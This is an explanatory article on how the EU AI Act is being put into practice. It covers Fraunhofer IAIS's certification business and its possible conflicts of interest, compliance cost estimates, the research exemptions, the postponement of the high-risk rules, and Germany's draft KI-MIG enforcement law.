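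### An institute that promotes testing and earns from it

One of Wrobel's last examples was CertAI, a service the reinsurer Munich Re was using to build a new AI assessment business. CertAI examines finished AI systems and the processes behind them, and gives customers a quality seal and a detailed report. It uses the AI Assessment Catalogue, and the institute helps with the product tests as technical partner. The slide includes the claim that the catalogue "sets standards for AI product assessments on the market", but no market figures.

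The institute therefore develops a test method, helps write standards, discusses certification with the European Commission and takes part in commercial assessments. Its publicly funded research also has a commercial purpose. According to DIN's project page *Certified AI*, the certification project the institute leads aims to turn its results into "concrete economic offers".

Smuha and Yeung argue that the EU's approach has created a flourishing certification market without reliably producing trustworthy products. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess, but this rule does not cover voluntary seals such as CertAI's.

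Several facts count in the institute's favour. It offers the catalogue free, so other testers can use it. The certification project also involves DIN, two universities besides Bonn, and, as an associated partner, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which makes it harder for the institute to shape the criteria alone. Most importantly, the 2020 paper that Wrobel co-led advised against requiring certificates for most AI systems, advice one would not expect from someone who only wanted to sell more tests.

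None of this removes the conflict of interest, and Wrobel does not discuss it on the slides. The best answer would be evidence that systems that pass such assessments cause less harm than similar unassessed systems. The slides contain no such comparison, so a company considering a seal has little basis for judging whether it is worth the price.

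## After adoption: costs for companies and room for research

Once the Act was law, companies needed to know what compliance would cost, and research institutes needed to know how much of their work the Act covered. Both questions affect Wrobel's institute, which sells help with compliance and builds AI systems.

The closest Wrobel is known to have come to commenting on the adopted Act is a quotation in a Fraunhofer IAIS press release of 17 February 2025, *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten*. The institute was opening a department for testing AI, led by Maximilian Poretschkin. Wrobel said the department would help the institute respond to companies that want quality assurance for AI to be technically sound, legally secure and economical. In 2021, he and Poretschkin had likewise asked for commercially viable tests. But he was describing what customers want, and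 he did not say whether the Act's requirements are too demanding for them or should apply later.

In the Fraunhofer IAIS release *Multilingual und Open Source* of 26 November 2024, he presented Teuken-7B, an open language model that the institute helped to develop, as an alternative from public research. He did not mention the Act there.

Poretschkin spoke for the institute in two other releases about the Act. The first, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), announced a voluntary quality seal, partly meant for AI systems that the Act hardly regulates. The second came out in August 2024, four weeks after the Act entered into force.

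### What the institute offers companies

In Fraunhofer IAIS's August 2024 release, *»AI Act« als Chance*, Poretschkin welcomed the legal framework for AI. He added that people often lacked experience in applying it to specific cases, as was also true when the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was introduced. The institute offered to supply that experience.

Its service works on three levels. First, the company draws up a plan at a workshop. It then sets goals and limits for its use of AI, decides who is responsible for what, and writes guidelines for judging quality and risk. Finally, its developers build those guidelines into their work and try them out on a few initial applications.

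Lennard Helmer, an engineer at the institute, said his team had turned the Act's rules into more than 80 controls, spread over the phases of developing an AI system. For the CV-sorting software, one control might be to check before training that the past applications include enough women. The team also links risk management to measurements, so a company can judge some risks by numbers as well as discussion.

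The figure of 80 roughly indicates how much there is to check, but not the cost. A control could take an hour or a month, and the release gives no prices or working times.

### What compliance costs

In an estimate published with its 2021 draft, the European Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system of about €170,000, and the conformity assessment to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

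The quality management system is a much larger expense for a company that does not already have one. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year. For a company with ten such products, the set-up cost would be €19,300 to €33,000 per product. A start-up with one product would spend more on the management system than on the product. Article 17 reduces this burden by letting providers adapt the system to their size.

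Estimates differ on how many companies would face these costs. In 2022 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, and several AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. A third of the start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would.

One figure is a share of start-ups and the other is a share of systems. The start-ups were guessing how a draft of the law would apply to them, and those worried about it may have been more likely to answer. The exception in Article 6(3) has since removed some listed uses from the high-risk category.

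appliedAI did better in 2023, when it classified 106 business uses of AI itself. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The true share in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. This is stronger evidence of an unclear law than of an excessive one, although a company that cannot tell whether it is covered may have to pay lawyers either way.

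Before the Act was adopted, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed eight people who work with AI in different industries for their paper *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*. The interviewees wanted a certification process that companies could carry out, with transparent steps and clear roles for the authorities. Kutz and colleagues, some of whom work at other Fraunhofer institutes, also found the Act too imprecise for developers to follow without standards.

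Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for a 2025 article on AI standards in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Many thought they would have too little time between the publication of the standards and the start of the obligations. They expected to need about a year to implement a single standard.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. A main complaint was that the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small firms often struggled to find out which rules applied to them and how to prove that they complied with several at once.

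None of these samples is large or random, so they can show what kinds of problems companies have but not how common they are. Kilian also has competing interests. He runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI and is a partner of Fraunhofer IAIS in the quality seal project, so strict testing rules could bring him business. But he has represented the German AI industry association, whose members would have to pay for the tests. In evidence to the Bundestag, the German parliament, which the association published, Kilian (2024) called for lean implementation and clear responsibilities to avoid delaying approvals.

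### The case for keeping the obligations

Most of these complaints are about unclear, overlapping or badly timed rules, which the EU can fix without giving up the requirements themselves. Hacker, Kilian and Costas want to simplify the Act without weakening its protection. The 2026 amendments, such as the change for machinery, have already done some of this.

The harm the Act is meant to prevent is also real. Kutz and colleagues looked at cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. More than 15% involved physical harm, and more than half involved psychological harm or damage to civil rights or to social and political systems. In nearly half the cases where a particular group was harmed, the basis was ethnicity or gender. These figures support the Act's concern with discrimination as well as physical safety, but the database contains only incidents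 that became public, so they cannot show how often AI causes harm or how much of it the Act would prevent.

Voluntary labels are a weak substitute. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?*, cite a study of products sold as sustainable on large German shopping sites. Only 14% carried a credible label from an independent examiner, while two thirds had a label invented by the maker or seller. AI companies would also be tempted to invent their own labels. The twelve authors, who include Poretschkin but not Wrobel, distrust self-assessment, as Smuha and Yeung do. This is an argument for stricter checks than the Act requires of most high-risk systems.

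Some companies see an advantage in the law. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO said in an interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme that the Act had created a clear framework for using AI. Her experience may not be typical, because a large supplier that already has to follow strict safety rules can adapt more easily than a start-up.

### Where research ends and the Act begins

The Act has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. For instance, a university that builds a CV sorter to study how such software discriminates would not have to carry out a conformity assessment.

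Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system until the system is placed on the market or put into service, even if the aim is to sell it. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

This second exemption matters more to an applied institute, and it ends in two situations:

- **A customer starts using the system.** Suppose an institute gives an employer a prototype that ranks real applicants. The system is now in service, and it makes no difference that it is called a prototype or that the employer got it free. Whoever supplies it under their own name is the provider and has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. If the employer had commissioned the software and put it into service under its own name, the employer would be the provider.
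- **Someone tests the system in real conditions.** Running the prototype on old applications in a laboratory is exempt. Trying it on people who are currently applying for a job is not. Under Article 60, the provider needs a test plan approved by the market surveillance authority and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's results. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

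The second rule can be awkward for researchers because a laboratory test may miss problems that appear only in use, as with the blurred eye scans in Thailand. But if a faulty prototype rejects a job applicant, the applicant still loses the job, as they would with a finished product.

Teuken-7B shows how hard it can be to draw the line. The project released one version for research only and another that companies may build into their products. The commercial version cannot be "solely" for research. The research version is less clear, because its users may only do research with it, but the project developed the underlying technology for companies as well. (As a general-purpose model, Teuken-7B would fall under a different set of rules from high-risk systems, but Article 2(6) applies to both.)

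In its 2025 position paper on the German implementing law, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft welcomed the exemptions but called them largely unclear and in places contradictory, because they are scattered over several articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act). It asked for official guidance so that research organisations would not drop important projects for fear of fines. It did not name any project that had been dropped.

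By its own figures, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft gets €3.1 billion of its €3.6 billion a year from contract research, so much of its work is close to the point where the exemptions end. Two employees of Wrobel's institute, Poretschkin and Nicolas Flores-Herr, contributed to the paper, but Wrobel is not listed as a contributor.

### What the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft wanted

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft summarised its position in a press release of 14 October 2025, *Fraunhofer begrüßt geplantes Gesetz zur Durchführung der EU-KI-Verordnung in Deutschland*. Its president, Holger Hanselka, called for "smart regulation instead of bureaucracy". Axel Müller-Groeling, the board member for digitalisation, asked that public research bodies have access to the planned regulatory sandbox.

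In a regulatory sandbox, developers test an AI system for a limited time, following an agreed plan and an authority's guidance. Participants who follow the plan and the guidance in good faith do not risk fines under the Act, although they remain liable for any damage. The German draft gave small companies and start-ups priority. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft argued that research and its transfer to companies go together, because a company may still be adapting one model when a better one replaces it.

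The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft also wanted the sandbox to be separate from day-to-day supervision. The draft put the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications, in charge of both, and companies might avoid the sandbox if they feared drawing attention to their faults. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft otherwise supported making the agency the central authority, to avoid differing interpretations. It accepted that existing product authorities, such as those for medical devices, should remain responsible for their own areas.

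Two further proposals would have changed how strictly the law is applied. Under the first, a company could ask the agency for a binding decision on whether its system is high-risk or complies with the Act. If the agency missed a legal deadline, the request would count as approved. This would give small companies the certainty they lack, but an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous system by failing to reply.

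The second was a grace period for fines until all the standards and official guidelines were available. The obligations would still have applied during this period, so an authority could have ordered a company to correct a faulty system without fining it. The EU went further and postponed the obligations themselves.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Two delays made the original timetable hard to keep. The first was in the harmonised standards, which Kutz and colleagues had still expected in 2025. Without them, providers would have had no agreed benchmark, and makers of biometric systems would have needed a notified body.

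The second delay was in the member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate notified bodies. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A German company that needed an outside examiner might therefore have had to look for one in another EU country, if one existed there.

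In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the obligations until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date by which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, and the Digital Omnibus on AI sets them. The original dates below come from *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview by the law firm Freshfields.

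| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as CV sorting | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first group gains 16 months and the second a year. If the standards are late again, the obligations will start without them.

The postponement also has a lasting effect because, under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the obligations start generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore buy CV-sorting software in November 2027 and use it for years without its maker carrying out a conformity assessment. Companies that prepared for the 2026 deadline have already paid for work that their competitors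 can put off.

### The German implementing law

The Act applies directly in every member state, but Germany still needs a law that decides who enforces it. The government's draft is the KI-MIG (AI market surveillance and innovation promotion act). The cabinet approved it on 11 February 2026 (Friedrich 2026, *KI-MIG decided*). In March it was before the Bundestag, which asked experts for their opinions.

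The draft divides supervision among several authorities. BaFin, the financial regulator, would supervise AI at the banks it already oversees. Kilian (2026) supported this in his evidence because BaFin has experience checking AI components in credit risk models. He was more critical of the plan to let each federal state supervise the AI systems of its own public bodies. Germany's 16 states could interpret the same requirement differently.

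Fetic (2026), who has also written about AI supervision for the appliedAI Institute, thought that one or a few authorities would interpret the law more consistently. She attributed the draft's approach partly to time pressure. But a central agency would have to build knowledge of banking or medicine that existing regulators already have.

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft continued to lobby on the Act. In June 2026, its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Generative KI in die Anwendung bringen* (2024), still listed fast implementation with little bureaucracy as a goal.
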